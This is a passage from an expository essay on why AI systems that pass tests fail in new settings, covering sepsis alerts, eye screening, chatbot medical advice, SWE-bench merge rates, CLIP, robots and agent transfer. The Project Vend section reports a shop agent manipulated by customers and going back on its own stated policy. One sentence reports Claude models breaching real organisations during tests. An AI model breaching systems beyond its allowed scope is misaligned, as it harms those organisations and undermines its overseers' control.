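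There are exceptions. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) introduced a method that gives the model a description of each environment, such as "a pencil sketch", instead of trying to remove whatever is specific to that environment. The method beat ordinary pooled training in most tests on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, though the gain was marginal for the largest models. Research on image segmentation, the task of labelling every part of a picture, has also moved away from extracting stable features. According to *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), newer methods are mostly designed to preserve what a model learned in broad pre-training.

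Average scores may also be the wrong measure for some purposes. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) compares a rule with a 30% error rate in every environment to one with no errors in half of all environments and a 50% error rate in the rest. Ordinary training picks the second rule because its average error rate is only 25%, but a hospital where that rule is wrong half the time would be better off with the first.

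### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that a system needs causal knowledge if it has to cope with enough kinds of change. This holds even if ordinary training does as well as methods designed to find stable relations.

An agent's regret is how much worse it does on average than the best possible agent. The changes considered here are interventions that fix a variable or alter its value, such as dropping every apple, and random mixtures of these interventions. If an agent makes the best decision under every such mixture, then in almost all cases one can work out the causal diagram and the probabilities for everything that affects the outcome from its decisions alone. If its regret is small, one can work out an approximation whose errors grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an approximately correct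 causal model is enough to keep regret low under these changes.

An agent's decisions can reveal a probability, as in the apple example. The agent has to guess whether a hidden apple is bruised, knowing that someone will drop it with probability m and will otherwise make sure it is sound. Dropped apples bruise 80% of the time, so the chance of a bruise is 0.8m, and the best guess changes from "sound" to "bruised" when m passes 62.5%. An observer who knows nothing about apples can find this switching point by varying m, and can then calculate the bruising rate as 0.5/0.625 = 80%. The proof applies the same idea to whole diagrams.

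The theorem relies on demanding premises. In the idealised case, the agent knows which change has occurred, whereas a real system usually has to work that out. The agent's decision also can't affect the environment. This holds for an apple classifier, but not for a driverless car or a published forecast of beach crowds. The range of changes is vast because it covers every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable, including variables the agent can't observe. New variables fall outside the model, so an agent with a perfect diagram of one orchard may still fail when somebody introduces a new kind of polish.

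The theorem requires very little of an agent that faces few changes. A system that stays in the first orchard can rely on crate colour without knowing why it works. If only the use of crates ever changes, the system can ignore crates and still doesn't need to know how apples bruise. Similarly, the orbit network could predict familiar kinds of orbit well without ever having to adapt to a change in the forces.

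Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extended the result to agents whose actions do affect their surroundings. "World model" has many meanings, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, but here it means an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The agent has to pursue goals made up of as many as n steps, and its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Anyone who can consult its choices can then estimate each P with an error of at most

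√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose a robot's grip succeeds 80% of the time. An observer can estimate that figure by having the robot choose between two goals, such as "succeed at most k times in 100" and "succeed more than k times", because its preference will change when k is near 80. If the robot achieves the best possible success rate on goals of up to 11 steps, the estimate is accurate to within 18 percentage points. For goals of up to 101 steps, the margin is 6 points, or 8 if the robot achieves only half the best possible rate.

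An agent that pursues only immediate results does not need such a model. Richens and colleagues prove that the behavior of even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing useful about the probabilities. For example, a robot that always presses the better of two buttons behaves the same way whether the buttons work 80% and 20% of the time or 51% and 50%.

The later theorem also assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. The second assumption rules out irreversible events, such as breaking a glass, and the third rules out most of what makes a setting open. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions, have an excellent model of its training environment, and still fail elsewhere.

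### When the structure is unknown or changes

Causal knowledge would solve much of the transfer problem, but people often lack it. Arjovsky and colleagues ask what a causal diagram of the pixels in a photograph would look like. They also note that the gas law PV = nRT, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, holds across a great many experiments but is hard to draw as a causal diagram. A stable relation can therefore be useful even if nobody knows what causes what.

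More seriously, the mechanisms themselves may change. Cartwright calls the causal principles used in policy "local and fragile" because the arrangements behind them differ between places. She also cites Chicago School economists, who argue that a government acting on a causal relation may alter the habits that produced it. The econometrician David Hendry recommends simple forecasting models that adapt quickly to new data over realistic causal ones, since a causal model that was once accurate may no longer be.

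This is a good objection to expecting a single diagram to hold everywhere, but a developer seldom needs the whole diagram. She can decide whether crate colour will be useful in the next orchard by asking the pickers how they choose crates, without knowing the chemistry of bruising.

People can often test an assumption about a place they can already visit. The second city could try the exercise programme on a few hundred old patients, with a comparison group. If the patients gained 10 points instead of 30, the city would learn, before paying for the full programme, that something besides age mattered. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call the assumptions behind all these methods untestable and think only time can tell whether a choice was good, which is true of assumptions about the future.

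## What happened when tested systems met real use

A system can do well in a test and still disappoint its users, even if its rule transfers perfectly, when the test measured only part of the job. Suppose a packing shed buys the apple model and also needs to remove mouldy fruit. The model may find bruises as well as before, but nobody trained or tested it on mould, so the packers still have to check every apple by hand. If dark red skin hides the bruises from the camera, the fault is different because the rule itself has stopped working.

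A developer can often identify the fault by repeating the original test on cases from the new setting. If the score falls, the rule has failed to transfer. If the score holds up but the work still goes badly, the test didn't measure something the work depends on. Real cases often involve both faults.

### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection in which organs start to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so in 2018 the American medical records software company Epic Systems released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from their records. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

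Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre and found an AUC of 0.63. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases at the alert threshold the hospital used and wrongly flagged 17% of the other patients. Because only 7% of stays involved sepsis, only about 12% of alerts were correct, and staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis.

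Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed Epic's definition of sepsis. As he explains in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary. It also dated each case from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, and the model used antibiotics as one of its cues. An order for antibiotics is good evidence of sepsis, but it shows that a doctor already suspects an infection, much as a chest tube in an X-ray shows that a doctor has already found the collapsed lung. The Michigan team excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened, since a warning is of little use by then.

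Singh objected to the definition Epic used, not to its calculations. Much of the drop to 0.63 may therefore come from a test that measured agreement with doctors instead of early warning. But the model's performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that checks at other hospitals produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses.

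Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction tool in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and each hospital can fine-tune it on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it first. The researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of the sepsis cases it scored.

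| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients flagged who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version largely succeeded. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for it, and the independent figures are about as good or better. The old version, which ran silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84 and did worse at every site. The new version also seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions than the old one did. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the clinician's first sign of suspicion, the AUC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site.

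The differences between sites still matter. The model did best where a larger share of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, probably because sepsis that develops later, in patients who are already very ill, is harder to predict. A hospital also can't safely use another hospital's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of its own 14, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth, which is the effect of label shift.

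The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis before they had a blood count. The researchers excluded them on Epic's advice, because the model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the remaining 70% means catching about 42% of the total.

The alerts may have influenced the results too. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert could prompt a clinician to order both, helping to produce the outcome it predicted. This effect was probably small, because sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, but that comparison is limited because the hospitals had already been using the old version's alerts. The study shows that a prediction can transfer to several hospitals if each one supplies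 its own data. It does not show that the alerts help patients, and it was not designed to measure whether fewer patients died.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina, and a specialist can see the damage in a photograph of the back of the eye. Google developed a system to read these photographs. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) describes a test of such a system on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. This was a much better test than most because the images were real and came from the country where clinics would use the system. But all of them were clear enough to judge ("gradable").

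In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics, where photographs had to be taken before the system could read them. They found that several features of the surroundings and the way people worked affected the system's performance. For example, a photograph taken in a badly lit room may be too poor to read. The earlier test had covered only how well the system read good photographs, so it couldn't show how often this would happen or what the nurse should do when it did.

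*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later study, covered more of the screening process. It reports results for 7,651 patients screened at Thai clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave its readings on the spot and was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. The learned rule did transfer, in a programme that had decided beforehand what to do when the rule couldn't be applied. The programme referred patients for an examination if their photographs were unreadable, and specialists reviewed every image as a precaution.

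### Medical advice from a chatbot

A nurse using an eye-screening system at least knows what kind of input it needs, but someone asking a chatbot about a headache may not. Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at Oxford tested how much this matters in a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Three language models working alone named the right condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance, in 56.3%, according to the publisher's summary (Nature Asia, *Medicine*, 2026). The researchers recruited 1,298 people in Britain to work through the same scenarios. Some used one of the models, and the control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. People who had a model identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5%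 of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

The scenarios and models hadn't changed, so the difference must come from putting a person between them. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that people often didn't know what information to give and that small changes in wording could change the models' answers a great deal. The models also often mixed good advice with bad, and people found it hard to tell them apart. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026) gives an example involving bleeding on the brain. One participant described a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly said to go to hospital. Another described the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible", and the model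 advised lying down in a dark room.

The main problem here is that the test measured only part of the job. In a written medical case, someone has already picked out the relevant facts, whereas a doctor has to ask for them. A doctor who heard "terrible headache" and "stiff neck" would want to know how suddenly the pain began. But the headache example also suggests that the models' rules were too sensitive to phrasing and failed to transfer from doctors' writing to patients'. Researchers could estimate the size of each effect by giving the participants' messages to doctors. If the doctors could identify the condition from those messages and the models couldn't, the problem would lie in the models' rules.

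Accuracy fell less for choosing an action (about 12 percentage points) than for naming the condition (about 60), mostly because the models had been mediocre at choosing an action to begin with. The trial was also somewhat artificial, since the participants were not ill and worked from a script. A real patient can notice a new symptom halfway through a conversation, but may also be too frightened to describe it well. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and a newer one that asks better questions might do much better with the same people.

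### Novices in a laboratory

Leading models have also outscored experts on written tests of biology. This worried researchers and governments, because such models might help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested whether models help novices in the laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on a series of tasks without human guidance. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models of the time, and 76 could use only the internet.

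Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence. Nine successes are too few to show whether the models made a difference. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting a novice's chances to a quarter or more than doubling them. Even if ten people in the model group had succeeded, twice as many as in the other group, a lead at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven.

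Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that people with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the tasks, whether or not they finished. The models most likely helped a little, though they may not have helped at all, and a very large benefit is improbable.

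The written tests had again covered only part of the job. They mostly measured knowledge of facts or the ability to solve short problems, while the trial also required manual skill and weeks of persistence. Participants also had to get correct answers from the models, which often gave wrong ones on some tasks. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with models came to think the models had helped them less, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. These findings apply to mid-2025 models and to people new to laboratory work.

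### Code that passes its tests

In each of these cases, people can argue about how much the setting changed and how much the test left out. Software allows a cleaner comparison because two judges can examine the same piece of work.

SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark, gives a model 500 real problems from shared software projects and runs automated tests on its solutions. In the projects themselves, maintainers decide whether to merge a proposed change into the main version. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, wanted to know whether maintainers would merge the solutions that pass the tests.

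METR's first attempt, *Research Update* (2025), was small and used problems from outside the benchmark. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 problems from two large projects and passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of its solutions, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be merged as it stood. The four that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation or formatting. The solutions still had value, since METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to repair one that had passed, whereas the original problems had taken people an average of 1.3 hours.

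In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 solutions from five models and 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already merged. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human-written solutions, so METR treated 68% as a full score.

On that scale, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests. A model that passed the tests on 60% of problems would therefore satisfy maintainers on about 36%. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

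Distribution shift can't explain the gap, because the automated tests and the maintainers evaluated the same code for the same problems. The tests checked whether the code did certain things. The maintainers also cared whether it was readable, followed the project's conventions and left the rest of the program working. They found that some of the code didn't solve the original problem.

A partial test can still cause transfer to fail if developers train models on it. If reinforcement learning rewards only what automatic checks can score, a model may get little practice at writing code that others can maintain. METR raised this as a possible reason for the gap in its first comparison, but neither comparison tests it.

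METR does not present the gap as a permanent limit. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises the work. Clearer instructions might fix many of the style complaints. The newest model in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, and much stronger models have appeared since. METR had also found that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed experienced developers down. Its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) says that newer models probably speed them up, but that METR's method of measuring this has become unreliable.

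Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that people write such tests to check one particular solution, so they may reject another that works. When METR's maintainers reviewed some failed solutions, they found a valid one for only one problem in 27. In that sample, at least, the tests were much more often too lenient than too strict.

### A simulated shop and a real one

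An agent that runs a business has to deal with the results of its earlier decisions and with customers who learn how it behaves. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine and described it in *Vending-Bench* (2025). Each task, such as ordering stock or setting a price, is simple, but the models' performance often declined over long periods.

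Some models nevertheless did well on average. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs Project Vend*, a secondary account by a software company, reports that leading models earned thousands of dollars in the simulation, while a human earned $844. It adds that results varied between runs, some of which ended in a "meltdown".

Andon Labs then helped Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, open a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, named Claudius for the project, ran the shop in early 2025. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages, and the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time it told customers to send money to an account that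 didn't exist. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. After an employee pointed this out, Claudius announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

The simulated earnings that IntuitionLabs singles out came from other companies' models, so they can't be compared directly with Claudius's losses. The main difference between the simulation and the shop was probably the customers. The simulation included only the kinds of customer its programmers thought of, while Anthropic's employees started trying to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. Anthropic also suspects that Claudius gave in so easily because it was trained to be helpful. If so, Claudius carried over a learned rule, agreeing to reasonable requests, that is usually right for an assistant but often ruinous for a shopkeeper.

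By December 2025 the shop was doing much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the second phase, loss-making weeks largely disappeared and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had replaced the old model with Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic thought this last change was among the most useful.

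Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager, but this change was less successful. The manager cut discounts by about 80% but approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It was based on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

Too much changed at once to tell how much each change contributed. The setting had also become easier, because the employees had grown tired of pressing for discounts. Some had moved on to other tricks. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both AI systems were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. When Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters use the shop, they found ways to get things free.

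Andon Labs has since made its simulation harder. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that the second version lasts a simulated year and that another version has several agents competing, each with its own machine. The original had no rivals. Even with these changes, a programmer would probably not think to simulate something like the onions.

Everyone knew that outsiders could try to trick the office shop, but testers can also be wrong about whether a setting is closed. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations that people had assumed were closed (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

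## How far broader training closes the gap

The apple developer's first model learned from one orchard. Suppose she starts again with photographs from 99 orchards, chosen at random from all those that might buy her system. If the next customer is also chosen at random, the chance that its apples are darker than any she has photographed is 1 in 100, because each of the 100 orchards is equally likely to have the darkest apples. With nine training orchards, the chance would be 1 in 10.

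Training on many orchards also makes local cues less useful. Blue crates may hold mostly bruised apples in one orchard, mostly sound ones in another and a mixture in a third. Brown patches indicate bruises in nearly all of them, so training that reduces the average error will favour brown patches. A large network could instead learn a separate crate rule for each orchard, but it would have to learn 99 rules instead of one. The developer doesn't have to know which cues are unreliable or draw a causal diagram for this to work.

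This argument holds as long as the new orchard comes from the same population as the old ones. If all 99 are in one country and the next is in another, the 1 in 100 figure no longer applies.

### Similar pictures and whole styles

Models trained on ImageNet's photographs usually do much worse on drawings of the same objects. OpenAI's CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the web. It classifies a picture by choosing the description that fits it best, so it can be tested on ImageNet without training on ImageNet's labels. Used this way, CLIP shrank the "robustness gap", the loss of accuracy on naturally shifted versions of ImageNet, by up to 75%. The benefit almost entirely disappeared when OpenAI adapted CLIP with the full set of ImageNet labels.

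The captions don't seem to explain CLIP's advantage in robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) compared models that learned from captions with ordinary classifiers trained on the same images. The two kinds were about equally robust, and both were far less robust than CLIP. According to *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), CLIP's advantage generally disappeared on shifts other than natural ones.

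If CLIP's training data made the difference, the reason might be that it included pictures very like the test pictures. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using an open collection of web images. They trained a CLIP model on about 200 million of these images plus ImageNet's own, and it classified 50.2% of a set of sketches correctly. Then, for each sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet and removed every web image that was even more similar. This removed 8.3 million images, and a model trained on the rest classified 44.8% of the sketches correctly.

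A model trained only on ImageNet that was equally accurate on ordinary photographs would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches. Very similar images therefore accounted for only about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage. But although the researchers had removed sketches of dogs that resembled a test sketch of a dog, the training data still contained sketches of cats and many other things.

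A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed the whole style from the training data (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They labelled thousands of images by hand as photographs, "renditions" (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or unclear cases, and trained a classifier to sort the rest. At least 6.4% of the images left over from the earlier experiment were renditions. They then trained CLIP models on different sets of 57 million images and tested them on cleaned collections of each style.

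| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When trained without renditions, the model lost more than half its accuracy on them but none on photographs. Training on more photographs didn't close the gap. On most of the rendition tests, the photograph-only models scored about 40% as high as the models trained on random samples, whether the training set contained 4 million images or 57 million.

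Mayilvahanan and colleagues say that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising beyond the training data, and that their result directly challenges the earlier paper. "Illusion" fairly describes the model's ability to handle an unseen style, but the model still works for someone who wants to classify sketches. The two experiments are also fairly compatible. A model seems not to need close matches to a test picture if it was trained on plenty of other pictures in that style, but it performs badly if the training data had none. Photographs did help a little, since models trained on more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach the same score.

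### Robots in unfamiliar homes

A robot can't learn to tidy from pictures alone, and examples of its movements are slow to collect, but a simulator can produce them quickly. In domain randomisation, programmers choose the lighting, textures, friction and object weights for each simulated episode at random from wide ranges, so that the real room will resemble one more variation. In 2017, for example, Josh Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector on simulated images with unrealistic random textures and used it to guide a real robot arm.

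Training on a wide range of conditions can prepare a robot for changes whose causes nobody thought of. Suppose the simulated tables have friction values between 0.1 and 1.0, and a spill lowers a real table's friction to 0.2. The robot has practised on tables that slippery, although the simulator contains no water. But the spill may also reflect a lamp into the camera, and training with random friction doesn't prepare the robot for the reflection.

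When many quantities vary, their ranges have to be very wide. If each of ten independent quantities has a 90% chance of falling inside its range, all ten do so in only 35% of rooms. But wide ranges can also make a robot perform worse. If it can't tell how slippery a cup is, it must grip every cup as if it were the slipperiest, and it may crush a paper one.

Data from real homes includes variation that programmers don't have to think of themselves. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that controls a two-armed robot on wheels. Its training included about 400 hours of household work by such robots in about 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first phase came from other sources, including different robots, laboratory tasks and labelled pictures from the web.

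To test the effect of variety, Black and colleagues trained versions of their model on 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Every version received the same number of distinct examples, so those with more locations had fewer from each. The robots then had to put dishes in a sink, pack items into a drawer, put away laundry and make a bed in mock rooms that were not in the training data. Average performance generally improved with the number of locations, and the 104-location version did about as well as a control version trained in the test rooms.

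This is impressive evidence for breadth, because it suggests that training on about a hundred homes removed most of the disadvantage of being in a new one. The comparison is rough, though, because the company ran each model only ten times on each of the four tasks when it tested different training mixtures. With 40 runs, Hoeffding's margin of error is 21 percentage points, so two models that look similar could differ noticeably. The company was also testing its own system, on tidying tasks like those in its training data. Still, the full model succeeded consistently in three real homes.

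The variety of homes was not enough on its own. Without the other sources, the robot did much worse, whether it was trained in the 104 locations or in the test rooms. Removing only the web pictures made no clear difference to the tidying tasks, but it made the robot significantly worse at picking out kinds of objects that weren't in the robot data. The robot had apparently learned what these objects look like from the web pictures and how to move objects from the robot data.

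### Agents in unfamiliar environments

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied transfer between five text-based environments: a shopping website, a search engine for answering questions, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. The study used reinforcement learning to train two small language models, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, in one environment at a time. The table gives the larger model's scores out of 100.

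| Training | Shopping | Search | Crafting | Household | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the five | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| Shopping | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| Search | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| Crafting | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| Household | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| Grid world | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training transferred very well within an environment but little to other environments. When the larger model trained only on easy shopping tasks, its score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. On average, it gained about 41 points in the environment where it trained but only 3.4 in the other four. The smaller model gained about 51 points where it trained and 3.3 in the others.

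Some of the individual effects are much larger than the averages. Training on search raised the shopping score by 18 points, apparently because the agent had learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole instruction into the search bar. Training in the grid world cut the shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent's dependence on a list of available actions, which the grid world supplies at every step and the other environments don't. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller model's shopping score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after training in the same grid world with the same list.

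An agent trained on household tasks failed in a different way when it had to use the search engine. In one example, it repeated nearly identical searches and gave the same answers until it ran out of turns. An agent trained on search also failed at first, but it made its queries more specific and recovered.

Agents trained in several environments did well in those environments. After the shopping agent also trained in the crafting game, it scored 82.5 there, slightly better than an agent trained only on crafting, and its shopping score barely changed. Training in all five environments one after another gave results comparable to training in a mix of them. This comparison shows how well a model can hold several skills but doesn't test how well they transfer, because an agent trained in all five has no unfamiliar environment left in the study.

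A better test of breadth is to train in two environments and measure performance in the other three. The study covered all 20 ordered pairs, and the average gain in the unseen environments was about 3.8 points, hardly more than the 3.4 after training in one. The order also mattered, as training in grid world and then search gave a score in the crafting game nearly 16 points higher than the reverse order.

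Two environments are very few, and both models are small and old. GPT-6 Astra's success in unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games shows that much stronger agents can do far better. The study is more useful as a warning that adding an environment can damage performance elsewhere, and that a developer may miss this if she tests only in the training environments.

### Learning about a setting after arrival

A system whose rule doesn't transfer may still cope with a new setting if it gets information about that setting. The apple developer can put ten labelled photographs from the new orchard into the model's context, the material it processes before it answers. This can change the model's answers without changing its weights. A system with a search engine can look up what the local variety normally looks like, and one with a colour-measuring program can compare patches of apple skin. The developer can also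 continue training the model on photographs from the new orchard, which changes its weights.

A few cases from a new setting may be enough if the system already represents the right possibilities. In the first orchard, 69% of apples in blue crates were bruised, compared with 20% where pickers chose crates at random. If someone checks ten apples from blue crates in a new orchard and finds two bruised, that result is about 165 times as likely under random crate choice as under the first orchard's practice.

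Adapting to a new setting is different from having a rule that already works there, which would be right about the first apple. A system that adapts needs information from the new setting, some sign that its old rule is failing, and time to recover from its mistakes. A grower with 100,000 apples can spare ten for checking, but a driverless car may get only one attempt at an unfamiliar hazard.

The method of adapting may itself fail to transfer. The household agent had a search engine and could read the results of its failed searches, but it did not use those results to write better queries. A model may also lose old skills as it gains new ones through continued training. Xi and colleagues found little such loss when they trained agents in two environments, but more in search and household tasks over longer sequences. The developer also has to repeat her tests after each update.

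Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, argue that adjusting a model can never be enough, because no adjustment can supply facts, such as yesterday's news or the contents of a private document, that appear in neither the training data nor the new cases. They make a similar claim about exact calculations too long for a network to perform reliably. They recommend systems that detect an unfamiliar case, choose among several responses, use outside resources, check the result and try again if the check fails.

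The part about missing facts is plainly right, but the formal argument adds little. Wang and colleagues say in the abstract that they prove some cases are out of reach, but the main text gives only a sketch of the proof. Their second result is that a model with outside resources can handle every case it could handle alone, and more if the resources supply something it lacks. They call this result "tautological by design". It shows that a successful sequence of actions exists, but not that the system will choose it. For example, a system that could have answered correctly by itself may consult the wrong document and get the answer wrong.

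The paper concedes that agents introduce new kinds of failure, and it withdraws an earlier claim that the agentic approach can do everything that adjusting a model can. It reports no new experiments. Its best practical point is that people can inspect a retrieved document or a tool's output more easily than a network's weights. But many transfer failures don't involve a missing fact. A model that treats chest tubes as the sign of illness will confidently classify an untreated patient as healthy, and a search engine won't help unless something first detects that the case needs further checking.

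Much therefore depends on whether the checking transfers to unfamiliar scenarios. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) built a checker for agents that use tools. It looks for details the user never gave, such as a flight date the agent made up. They attached it to two models. With Qwen3-4B, its AUC (1 is perfect) fell only from 0.966 on familiar kinds of scenario to 0.925 on unfamiliar ones, but with Llama-xLAM-2-8B it fell from 0.926 to 0.649. A separate language model trained as a judge showed the same contrast. Testing either checker only on familiar scenarios would have given a developer little reason to expect such different results.

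### Rare combinations

The main objection to relying on breadth is that combinations of conditions multiply faster than anyone can collect data. Suppose ten features of an apple photograph matter, such as variety, light and camera angle, and each has ten possible values, which makes ten billion combinations. A million photographs can include at most one in 10,000 of them, even if each value appears 100,000 times. Black and colleagues accept a version of this objection, since they consider it infeasible to cover complex household tasks simply by collecting more robot data.

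Combinations of unusual conditions can be common as a group even when each one is rare. Suppose a driverless car may meet any of 100 unusual conditions, such as thick fog or a broken traffic light, and each occurs independently on one trip in 1,000. Any given pair occurs together on one trip in a million, and any given three on one trip in a billion. There is a 37% chance that a log of a million trips contains no example of a given pair. But there are 4,950 pairs, and about one trip in 215 involves at least two of the conditions.

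The usual reply is that a system can learn the parts separately and combine them. The network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock did this for pairs it had not seen in training. The sketch experiments may be another case. A model that has seen sketches of cats and photographs of dogs might recognise a sketch of a dog, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues left open whether CLIP does this.

How much recombination can achieve depends on how strongly the conditions interact. Suppose each feature of an apple photograph changes the odds of a bruise by its own factor, whatever the other features are. The developer's model then has to learn only 91 numbers, a starting value and nine for each of the ten features. If every pair of features can also interact, it has to learn 3,736, which is still manageable with a million photographs. It has to learn ten billion only if every combination follows its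 own rule. So the number of combinations doesn't by itself show that broad training must fail.

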